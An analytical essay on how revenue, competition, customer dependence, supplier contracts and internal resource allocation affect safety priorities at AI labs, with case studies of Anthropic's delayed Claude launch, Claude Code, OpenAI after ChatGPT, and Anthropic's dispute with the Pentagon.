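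### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic could have released a chatbot before OpenAI. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the company finished training the first version of Claude in summer 2022, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose to continue internal safety testing instead of launching it. Anthropic then had about 50 employees. OpenAI launched ChatGPT roughly three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

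Amodei has said that he feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company had started one, he saw no reason to keep waiting. In a 2026 interview reported by NDTV, he estimated that the world had probably gained a few months and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI, which he called "very commercially expensive". Two years earlier he had been less sure, telling Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was not clear-cut.

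This account comes mainly from Amodei, whose company benefits from a reputation for caution. Nobody knows how many people would have used Claude in 2022, so we can only guess how much revenue Anthropic might have earned. Even so, Anthropic had a working chatbot and did not sell it, which counts against the idea that a lab will always release whatever it can. The decision was easier than it would have been a year or two later, because Amodei did not have to disappoint existing customers or cut a budget that depended on them.

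### How Claude Code began

Boris Cherny wrote the first version of Claude Code in September 2024, in an experimental group called Anthropic Labs. Nobody had asked him to, according to Traces' *Summary* of an interview with him. He wanted to learn how Anthropic's programming interface worked, so he built a simple chat program for the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Then he let the model run commands and asked it what music he was listening to, and it found out by writing a short script that queried his computer. Within two days, colleagues were using the prototype to write code.

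Cherny's first internal post about Claude Code got two likes, according to *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*. But when his team released a version company-wide in November, about 20% of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth, according to *How Claude Code is built* (2025). Cherny recalled in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) that Amodei asked him whether he was forcing people to use it. Anthropic's staff also debated whether to sell the tool or keep it for themselves.

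Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025, but few people outside the company used it at first. Use rose sharply in May, when Anthropic introduced the models Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Inter Capital, an investment site, puts Claude Code's annualised revenue (roughly, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026. In May 2026 Cherny said demand had grown 80-fold in a year, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic Claude Code负责人* (2026). By the end of October, Anthropic's annualised revenue from all its products was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), but that total does not show how much Claude Code contributed.

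Claude Code was less of an accident than Cherny's story suggests. Anthropic had been training models to write code since 2021. Dawn Drain, a researcher who joined that year, spent most of her first three years there trying to build a model that could program at least as well as she could. When the company first decided to make a product, in 2022, it built a coding assistant for a text editor. Both details come from Anthropic's own history of Claude Code, retold in iFeng's *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？* (2026). Anthropic wrote that history after the tool had succeeded, and the same early work would have looked like a dead end if the tool had failed. Still, Anthropic funded both Drain's work and the 2022 assistant, which shows that its leaders wanted models that could program.

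In Burgelman's terms, the models' coding ability came from an induced programme, and Cherny's terminal tool was an autonomous initiative that used that ability. Anthropic's leaders had also set up Labs to try new ideas, much as the company Burgelman studied in the 1970s had set up a division for new businesses. Besides Claude Code, Labs produced Anthropic's desktop app and MCP, a standard way to connect models to other software. Leaders who fund such a group can't predict what it will produce, but they can expect some of its successful products to compete for resources.

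### What Claude Code changed at Anthropic

The clearest effects are commercial. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* describes a tactical shift towards business customers, with Claude Code as an example. The tool has also changed how Anthropic works. Cherny said that each engineer was producing about 250% more code with no loss of quality, and that Claude Code now wrote all of its own code, although people still decided what to build.

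These changes may have made Anthropic more ambitious about using AI to develop AI. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as making this its core business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if the plan fails. A company whose engineers already rely on AI to write code has more reason to believe in such a plan. But Anthropic has cared about coding since 2021, so Claude Code may only have sped up something its leaders already wanted.

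The effect on safety research is harder to establish. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's products give its safety researchers something concrete to work on. For example, people used to approve each of Claude Code's actions and grew careless from clicking "yes" so often. Anthropic added a mode in which a second copy of Claude does the checking, and Cherny said that in tests it was safer than a tired person. The mode is useful safety work that came directly from a product, and it also makes Claude Code more pleasant to use.

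Anthropic's stated purpose is compatible with all of this. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Like OpenAI's charter, that wording sets no budget for safety research. Neither Cherny's interviews nor Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus shows whether Claude Code took compute or staff away from safety work, since neither breaks down how Anthropic uses its chips.

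### Whether OpenAI's priorities had already changed

The order of events at OpenAI suggests that success changed its priorities. The company had a small sales business and a chatbot it had nearly abandoned. Then millions of people started using the chatbot, and within three months OpenAI had a subscription, a bigger investor and a forecast that depended on those users.

*The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023) features the journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed ten current and former employees with a colleague, describing how this worked inside the company. Some people had joined OpenAI to build products. Others had joined because they believed the nonprofit that controlled it could halt the commercial work if necessary. ChatGPT confirmed both groups in their views. The first group took it as proof that the technology would sell, while the second saw 100 million people using it in unexpected and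 sometimes abusive ways and concluded that OpenAI should slow down. But the first group could now support its requests with customers and revenue forecasts, some of which the company would have to give up if it did what the second group asked.

OpenAI had started to turn towards products much earlier, though. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 but later decided they could not raise enough money that way. In 2019 they created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology. The next year OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through a programming interface. It also set up an Applied group to turn research into products. Evan Morikawa, who managed the group's engineering, recalled in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work?* that the group was brand new when he joined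 in October 2020.

Former employees told Kahn that OpenAI's broad research agenda had narrowed to language models, and that the pressure to work on these models grew after Microsoft's investment, partly because they could be sold. One called the leaders' talk of safety a "fig leaf" for business concerns. Altman and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, defended the narrower agenda as the most promising route to AGI. Sutskever also denied that OpenAI had given safety less weight. He said safety had once been one team's job, but every team was now responsible for it and the amount of safety work kept growing.

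The departures that led to Anthropic are weaker evidence of a commercial turn than people often assume. Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020, and seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them. Two people familiar with the split told the Financial Times that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft deal (quoted in Matuschak, *Anthropic AI*). Amodei has explained it differently, telling Fortune (2023) that his group believed models would keep improving with more compute, but that compute alone would not give them good values. He has also talked about trust. He did not present leaving as a protest against selling products, and his new company went on to sell them. Still, the departures may have affected what OpenAI did next, because many of those who left had worked on safety and were no longer there to object.

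OpenAI's interest in products explains why it had engineers, a powerful partner and a ready argument for commercial work when ChatGPT took off, but not why the company changed so much afterwards. In 2022 it expected to spend about $545 million and earn less than $30 million. Its leaders had wanted products for three years without finding one that could dominate the company, and they had tried to replace ChatGPT before it became that product.

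### Competition and Google's response

Google changed course in response to a competitor's surprise hit. It had a powerful chatbot called LaMDA but hesitated to release it because misuse could damage its reputation. After ChatGPT appeared, executives declared an emergency, and chief executive Sundar Pichai held meetings to redefine Google's AI strategy. The company planned 20 new AI products and decided to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Kahn takes these details from The New York Times, which relied on an internal presentation and unnamed insiders.

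Internal success can't explain Google's shift, since the successful product was another company's. But Google had an unusual amount to lose. Search brought in $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022, about 60% of Google's revenue, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might reduce that revenue. A research lab without such a business would have felt less pressure, at least at first.

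Competition also seems to have affected OpenAI before ChatGPT made it famous. Altman wanted to beat a rival, and a former employee told Kahn that OpenAI had limited access to its image generator, DALL-E 2, for fear of misuse, then quickly dropped the limits when Midjourney and Stability AI released competing products. OpenAI replied that it had widened access only after careful testing gave it confidence in its safety systems. Both accounts could be true, because competition can lead a company to finish its testing sooner.

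Amodei compares the industry to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. His own conduct in 2022 and 2023 was closer to what game theorists call an assurance game, in which a player is willing to wait as long as the others do. He held Claude back and released it only after a rival had released a comparable chatbot, whereas someone in a true prisoner's dilemma would have released it straight away. If other lab leaders are like him, a trustworthy agreement to wait might be enough to slow them down. If they are in a true prisoner's dilemma, they would break such an agreement unless someone punished them for it.

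### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The three explanations call for different remedies. If success redirects a lab, its leaders could protect the safety budget before launching anything. If the leaders prefer products, that would not help much, because they could remove the protection, so someone else would need the power to stop them. If competition is mainly responsible, a lab that restrains itself may just lose customers to others, so rules would have to cover the whole industry.

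The best evidence at OpenAI would be its 2023 budget as of October 2022, before anyone knew that ChatGPT would succeed. If that budget already assigned most new chips and staff to products, ChatGPT mainly changed which product received them. If it assigned most of them to research and OpenAI reversed this in January 2023, ChatGPT's success or competition must have caused the reversal.

The effects of ChatGPT's success and of competition are hard to separate, because ChatGPT's popularity alarmed Google within weeks and Google's plans then put pressure on OpenAI. Besides the dates, an investigator would need the requests that executives approved in those months and the reasons they recorded. A request for more chips because users were seeing error messages suggests that success drove the decision, while a request to bring forward a release because Google was about to announce something suggests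 competition did.

The evidence now public suggests that OpenAI's leaders were inclined towards products from 2019, that competition influenced when they released ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success determined how far and how fast the company changed. The third claim has the strongest support, from OpenAI's own forecasts and staff numbers. None of the evidence measures what happened to safety research, which could have grown, shrunk or stayed level while the product teams expanded.

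Claude Code offers a cleaner test because Anthropic's engineers adopted it in November 2024, three months before the company sold it, and outside demand took off only in May 2025. If safety researchers lost compute or colleagues to the tool during that first winter, customers can't have been the cause, and staff enthusiasm would be the more likely one. If the losses began after May, paying customers would be the first cause to investigate.

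## How revenue makes some decisions hard to reverse and others affordable

A company that earns money from a product comes to depend on its customers, and on the suppliers and investors who help it keep up with demand. This dependence makes it harder to withdraw the product or slow down. But the income also pays for research, and can let the company turn away a customer whose terms it dislikes. Which effect is stronger depends on who provides the money and what the company has already promised in return.

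### How customers influence a company without giving orders

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that every organisation needs things it can't produce itself, such as money and materials, and tends to meet the demands of whoever controls them, which is known as resource dependence. An outsider has the most influence when the organisation badly needs the resource, the outsider can decide freely who gets it, and nobody else can supply it. A bakery that sells most of its bread to a single supermarket will probably change the recipe if the supermarket asks, whereas a bakery with a thousand regular customers can ignore any one of them. Managers can reduce the organisation's dependence by finding more buyers, signing longer contracts or merging with a supplier.

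In *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, Christensen and Bower (1996) combined this idea with Bower's model of how projects get resources. They found that established makers of computer disk drives led the industry even in radical new technologies when their existing customers could use them, but fell behind on simpler drives that those customers did not want.

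Seagate, which made 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers, was one of their cases. Its engineers had working 3.5-inch drives by 1985. The marketing staff showed them to Seagate's main customers, who wanted more storage and had little use for a smaller drive that held less. The marketing staff then lowered their sales forecasts, and managers shelved the project. Newer companies sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers, improved them, and eventually took much of the desktop market as well.

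When customers asked for something else, Seagate's own staff concluded that the company should drop the smaller drive, though no customer had told them to. Customers could affect safety research at an AI lab in the same way, without objecting to it or even knowing it exists.

Of the 17 companies in the disk drive industry in 1976, all but IBM's drive operation had failed or been acquired by 1995. But 109 of the 129 later entrants also failed, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from listening to customers. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that researchers have published few quantitative tests of the broader theory Christensen built on this work, and that those tests don't confirm it. They suggest that most managers respond effectively to disruptive threats. This is a bigger problem for the claim that new technologies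 regularly topple leading firms than for the narrower claim that customers' wishes affect which projects get money.

### Intel's tie to the personal computer

Lock-in occurs when customers, contracts, investors and habits make it very hard for a company to change course. After Intel left the memory chip business, its success in microprocessors locked it in. Burgelman (2002) examined Andrew Grove's years as chief executive, from 1987 to 1998, in *Strategy as vector and the inertia of coevolutionary lock-in*. Grove replaced the open competition among projects that had taken Intel into microprocessors with a focused plan directed from the top. Intel and the personal computer industry then grew together. Faster chips allowed more demanding software, people bought new computers to run it, and those sales paid for Intel's next factories.

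Burgelman called the result co-evolutionary lock-in. He showed the inertia it caused by following four attempts to develop new businesses inside Intel. Craig Barrett, Grove's successor, compared the microprocessor business to a creosote bush, a desert plant that poisons the ground around it so that nothing else can grow.

Intel's dealings with Apple in the mid-2000s show the risk of this. Apple wanted a chip for the first iPhone but would not pay more than a fixed price, which was below what Intel forecast the chip would cost to make. Paul Otellini, who ran Intel at the time, turned the business down, partly because of a margin calculation similar to the one that had helped Intel leave a dying business in 1984. He told The Atlantic in 2013 that the cost forecast had been wrong and that Apple had sold a hundred times as many phones as anyone expected.

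Intel found it easier to leave the memory business partly because it already had income from microprocessors. By the late 1990s, it had no second product of comparable size. An AI lab whose main product turned out to be dangerous would likewise find it easier to withdraw that product if it had another source of income. But lock-in can also have benefits. Grove's narrow strategy was extremely profitable, and an AI lab could become dependent on customers who insist on reliable and secure models.

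### Paying customers and attached users

OpenAI had more than 100 million paying users by the autumn of 2026, and businesses and consumers each brought in about half of its $10 billion in quarterly revenue, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial website 金融界. If all those users were consumers, each would be paying about $17 a month. They have no influence individually, but they can get OpenAI to reverse a decision within a day when enough of them want the same thing.

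On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5 and removed the older model from the menu. Users protested immediately. Many preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some described the model as a friend. About a day later Altman said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed different from and stronger than their attachment to earlier technologies.

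OpenAI had sensible reasons to retire GPT-4o. Keeping an old model running takes chips and staff time, and OpenAI had needed to correct this one's excessive flattery that spring. It still decided that keeping its subscribers happy was worth the trouble. At first it restored GPT-4o only for paying users, which fits resource dependence theory, but a chip shortage would have been reason enough to leave out free users.

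The protest delayed the withdrawal but didn't prevent it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. At ChatGPT's size that could still be hundreds of thousands of people, but most of the model's other users had switched. A lab can therefore make a popular model easier to withdraw by giving notice and offering a good replacement. Withdrawal would be harder if the lab discovered a serious fault and had to remove the model overnight.

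Companies sometimes go ahead with changes that their users oppose. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a last resort. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that many users were furious. By August, OpenAI said its advertising business was on course to bring in $1 billion a year. That is about 2% of the company's annualised revenue, so OpenAI gave up Altman's earlier position for a modest sum, presumably hoping to earn much more later.

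Businesses brought in about 80% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, mostly by paying for what they used, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. These contracts formally leave both sides free, but in practice Anthropic has to keep satisfying its customers, because one that dislikes a new restriction can take its work to a rival the same week.

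### Contracts, investors and staff shares

Anthropic's obligations to its suppliers last much longer. Kahn reports that it has committed to spend at least $475 billion on future cloud computing, including at least $389.9 billion with Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI division. Anthropic owes much of this money even if its customers use little of that computing. Chip leases could bring the total to $750 billion, though Mowshowitz puts it at roughly $800 billion.

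Anthropic has started offering businesses lower prices if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. As of June 2026, its customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that it had yet to deliver. Anthropic has promised its cloud suppliers about 44 times as much as its customers have promised it. The company told investors that to generate the cash for these commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

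OpenAI has a similar tie to Microsoft. According to RTTNews, OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, more than $10 billion of it on services from Microsoft. Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest investors, so it gains as both a supplier and a shareholder when OpenAI builds bigger models.

Plans to spend on computing can change. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026 the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. The totals cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable, but suppliers and investors evidently accepted some revision. A supplier that wants to keep a large customer often prefers a smaller or later payment to a lawsuit.

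Investors sometimes attach conditions to their money. In March 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, on terms that could halve the amount if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional for-profit structure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed a restructuring in October. SoftBank did not force the change, which OpenAI's leaders already wanted, but anyone inside the company who wanted more time would have had to justify risking up to $20 billion.

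Employees have a stake too. OpenAI's spending on share-based pay rose to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). In October 2025, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. A year later the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Ignoring the effect of new shares, an employee with $1 million of stock at the earlier price would have about $2.5 million at the later one.

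Such an employee stands to lose a lot if a pause in releases halves the valuation. Safety researchers usually own shares too. They may still speak up, and an employee who has already sold some shares can afford to resign in protest. But share ownership gives almost everyone in the company a personal reason to hope the cautious view is wrong. It may also have affected how staff reacted in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman while an employee share sale was pending.

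### What OpenAI would lose with a tenth of its revenue

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up almost 50% from the second. Its operating loss, excluding share-based pay, was $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Operating costs other than share-based pay were therefore $20.9 billion, or $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

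Suppose a safety decision cost OpenAI a tenth of that revenue and its costs stayed the same:

loss = 20.9 − 9 = $11.9 billion

The loss would grow by $1 billion, or about 9%. With share-based pay included, the original loss is $13.5 billion, so the increase would be about 7%.

Losing revenue takes a larger share of profit from a company close to breaking even. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, or a profit of roughly $2.5 billion. A tenth of its revenue would equal two-thirds of that profit.

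| Company and quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating result | Result with a tenth less revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, second | $6.7bn | −$10.1bn | −$10.8bn | loss 7% larger |
| OpenAI, third | $10.0bn | −$10.9bn | −$11.9bn | loss 9% larger |
| Anthropic, third | $17.0bn | about +$2.5bn | about +$0.8bn | profit 67% smaller |

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through its partners. They may also adjust their results differently.

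Costs would probably not stay exactly the same. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI kept 39 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying the direct costs of its services, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. If that margin still applied and direct costs fell in proportion to sales, losing $1 billion in revenue would increase the loss by only about $390 million, or less than 4%.

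But OpenAI could save the rest only if it could stop paying for the chips its customers no longer needed. Otherwise, it could lend the spare chips to its researchers. A fall in demand might then give safety researchers more compute in the short run, while also giving executives a reason to lay them off.

### A single delay compared with promised growth

OpenAI could afford to delay a new model by a month. Its quarterly revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a delay had pushed all of that growth back by a month, the company would have earned about $1.1 billion less in the third quarter. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since much of the growth would have happened without the new model. Even so, the loss would have been about 1.5% of the more than $73 billion in cash and securities that OpenAI held earlier in the year.

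OpenAI's plans depend much more on its rate of growth. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue grew by 49% and its adjusted costs by 24%. If both rates continued, it would break even in about a year. But if revenue grew by only 18% a quarter, as it did in the second quarter, and costs still rose by 24%, its losses would grow every quarter. Neither calculation is a forecast, but they show why executives might accept a month's delay and resist anything that makes investors expect slower growth.

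Safety procedures differ in whether they delay a lab's releases once or keep slowing them down. If a lab adds a month of testing to every model but keeps starting new models at the same intervals, each release comes a month later than it would have, but the time between releases stays the same. The delay is roughly a one-time loss. If the lab can't start the next model until it finishes testing the last one, it might go from releasing a model every three months to releasing one every four. It will then grow more slowly for as long as it keeps the rule.

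At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, investors were paying about 25 times OpenAI's annualised revenue, which makes sense only if they expected much more growth. OpenAI had told them to expect large losses along the way. In documents reported by Fortune (2025), it projected an operating loss of roughly three-quarters of its revenue in 2028. It would therefore have to keep persuading investors to fund it for years.

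Anthropic was in a stronger position. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, it generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026 and had $131 billion on hand, so it could pay for a long delay out of its savings. But it clearly signed its supplier contracts expecting to become a much larger company. If $750 billion fell due under those contracts evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $75 billion a year, most of the $81 billion in annualised revenue it reported at the end of October. The real payments will not be even, and some agreements may last longer.

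The pressure therefore comes mainly from growth that the labs have already promised, and a single delay matters most when it makes that growth doubtful. Executives chose to make those promises. Anthropic's executives could have signed smaller contracts, but the company might then have had too few chips to serve its customers or keep up with OpenAI. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down how willing Anthropic is to accept real costs for safety. If investors buy shares without expecting such costs, they will have more reason to complain when the company accepts them.

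### Financial health and accidents in other industries

Economists have studied how companies' finances affect safety in industries that record accidents, and their results suggest that having more money usually improves safety. Nobody has published a comparable study of AI labs.

Nancy Rose, in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), compared the finances and safety records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, especially if they were small. A struggling airline might postpone maintenance or rely on less experienced crews. However, bad management could cause both low profits and accidents, in which case giving the airline more money would not make it much safer.

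Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw addressed this problem more directly in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016). They matched government records of injuries at individual American workplaces with the finances of the companies that owned them, and found that injury rates rose with a company's debt. To separate the effect of money from the effect of management, they also looked at events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a 2004 law that let companies bring foreign profits home at a reduced tax rate. Injury rates fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. Companies had evidently skipped some worthwhile safety spending because they lacked the money. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that injuries substantially reduced the companies' value.

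Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) found that healthy companies can put safety at risk too. It compared companies that had just met or barely beaten stock analysts' profit forecasts, and so were more likely to have strained to reach them, with companies that had missed their forecasts or beaten them comfortably. Injury rates were roughly 5 to 15% higher in the first group. Those companies had increased their employees' workloads and made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, a category that includes training and maintenance.

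The pattern was weaker where unions had more members, where injury claims had a larger effect on a company's insurance premiums, and among companies that did more business with the government. In those settings, someone outside management was more likely to notice the injuries or make the company pay for them. This suggests that selling shares to the public could put new pressure on an AI lab even if it brings in plenty of money, because analysts will publish a forecast every quarter. Safety research would be easy to trim in the last weeks of a quarter, since few customers would notice.

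The comparison has limits. An airline that crashes a plane loses the plane, its passengers' trust and often a great deal in compensation, and an injured worker is expensive to replace. These losses give even a selfish company a reason to spend on safety when it can afford to. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) argues that markets encourage care mainly where products harm their buyers or the accidents are small, and much less where catastrophes harm other people.

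An AI catastrophe could do more damage than any company could pay for. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover one. A profitable lab can afford to guard against such an event, but most of the harm would fall on others if it failed to. The three studies are therefore better evidence that a shortage of money harms safety than that plenty of money would protect the public from the worst AI risks.

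### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon, a powerful customer, to allow "any lawful use" of Claude. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had told his department in January to put that language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred the military from letting Claude wage lethal warfare on its own or using it for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept, and that Anthropic refused on the 26th.

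President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the wider government ban in March and ruled in August that the designation before her was unlawful. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not suggest that it really feared sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion under the other law. Anthropic has asked the full court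 to rehear the case.

The government's case was about the risk of future refusals as well as punishing a past one. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military that builds a supplier's model into its systems does have to worry that the supplier will later object to a mission. In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, the Pentagon was reducing its own dependence. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a department that did not trust the model could simply stop buying it.

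### What the refusal cost

The direct loss was small. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. Even if the Pentagon had spent all of that in one year, it would have been less than 1.5% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was $14 billion in February 2026.

The indirect cost could have been far larger. Defence contractors also had to stop using Claude for Pentagon work but could still use it for other purposes, according to MeriTalk. *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* (So, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Washington court the label was likely to affect its revenue and investors. The judges agreed in April that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but described it as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and left the label in place.

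Anthropic's total sales show no sign of a large loss. Its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that the number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February to more than 1,000 by early April, when the dispute was at its worst. Investors put more than $90 billion into the company in the first five months of the year, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

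Sales might have grown even faster without the dispute, and some government contractors may have quietly chosen another supplier. Anthropic still warned in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. The March injunction, which Anthropic could not have counted on when it refused, also spared it the full penalty by letting it keep working with other government agencies.

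### Whether commercial strength made the refusal possible

Anthropic's other customers made the refusal much easier to survive. If the Pentagon had provided half of the company's revenue, Amodei would have had to choose between accepting the terms and laying off a large part of the staff. Honda's Kawashima avoided the same kind of dependence when he turned down a department store's offer to sell his motorcycles.

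A lab may not have to be rich to keep its commitments. In 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and held back its first chatbot, which Amodei later said came at a high commercial cost. It had no customers to disappoint then. By the time of its refusal in 2026, it had so many that it could afford to lose one of the largest organisations in the world. Refusing may be hardest in between, when a company has one or two big customers and has hired staff to fill their orders.

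Commercial strength also can't explain why Anthropic wanted to refuse. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards, and Altman said it included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI was losing far more money than Anthropic, but it had far more cash than the contract was worth, so financial need alone is a poor explanation for its choice. The two companies may have disagreed about how much protection the contract's wording gave, or about whether a private company should overrule an elected government on lawful uses.

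The dispute was a costly test, because Anthropic gave up a deal and risked much more to keep a commitment. But the commitment was a limit on how one customer could use Claude, so Anthropic could keep it while selling to everyone else, training new models and growing as fast as before. Keeping a commitment to delay a model would affect all of Anthropic's customers at once and reduce the growth it needs to pay its suppliers.

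Refusing a supplier would be even harder than refusing the Pentagon, because Anthropic can replace the Pentagon's money with orders from other businesses but could not quickly replace the chips it gets from Amazon or Google. Its strategic partners generally hold non-voting shares, according to its prospectus, so they can't outvote the founders. They might still be able to put pressure on the company by delaying a data centre.

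## How safety teams compete for computing power and staff

Safety researchers start at a disadvantage when an AI lab's executives compare requests for chips and staff by measurable results. Economists analysed this problem in ordinary companies in the 1990s. The best-documented example at an AI lab is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced in July 2023 and dissolved ten months later.

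### Jobs with measurable and unmeasurable tasks

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that many employers pay a fixed wage, even when they have a good, objective measure of output, because most jobs include several tasks and workers who put more effort into one have less left for the others. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, the scores will probably rise, but teachers will take time from things the tests miss, such as teaching children to think for themselves.

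Suppose an engineer is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides her time. Her employer asks her to spend 20 hours building new features and 20 checking that they are safe, and she agrees because both pay the same. The employer then adds a bonus for each new feature. Every hour of checking now costs her part of the bonus, so she works 45 hours and spends all of them on features.

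If unchecked features are worthless, the employer has paid extra for nothing. If the value of the engineer's week is her hours building features multiplied by her hours checking them, it falls from 20 × 20 = 400 to 45 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured task is this essential, and people will do some work without a bonus, the employer does best to pay no bonus. Most real cases are milder, because unchecked work usually has some value and many engineers would keep checking their work out of professional pride.

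An employer can also redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that it should put easily measured tasks into some jobs and hard-to-measure tasks into others. It can then reward results on the first kind of task without drawing effort away from the second. For an AI lab, this is an argument for a separate safety team, whose members would not lose a bonus by doing safety work, though the head of that team would still have to ask executives for chips.

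### Headquarters that back likely winners

*Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) examines how a company's headquarters divides scarce money among its projects. A bank can refuse to lend to a project, but it can't move money from one borrower to another as headquarters can, because headquarters controls all the projects. Stein called this "winner-picking".

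Suppose two projects have $1 million each. The first earns $3 million and would earn another $2.5 million if it had a second million. The second earns $1.5 million. Together they earn $4.5 million. If headquarters moves the second project's money to the first, the company earns $5.5 million without raising any new funds.

The second project loses everything even though it was profitable. A safety team can likewise lose its chips, even if no one thinks its work is useless, when executives believe another team would get more out of the chips. Stein also found that headquarters may do better when it oversees a small and focused set of projects. An AI lab has such a set, but its executives can compare two language models far more easily than they can compare either one with research on supervising future models.

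Whether winner-picking favours revenue depends on what executives count as a return, as in the invented lab with 100 units of compute.

Some economists doubt that headquarters reliably move resources from weak divisions to strong ones. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explored why companies might do the opposite. In their model, managers of weak divisions have the least to lose by spending their time on lobbying, and the chief executive placates them with bigger budgets. An AI lab might likewise give its safety team more computing power and staff than the team's measured results would justify, to avoid embarrassing resignations.

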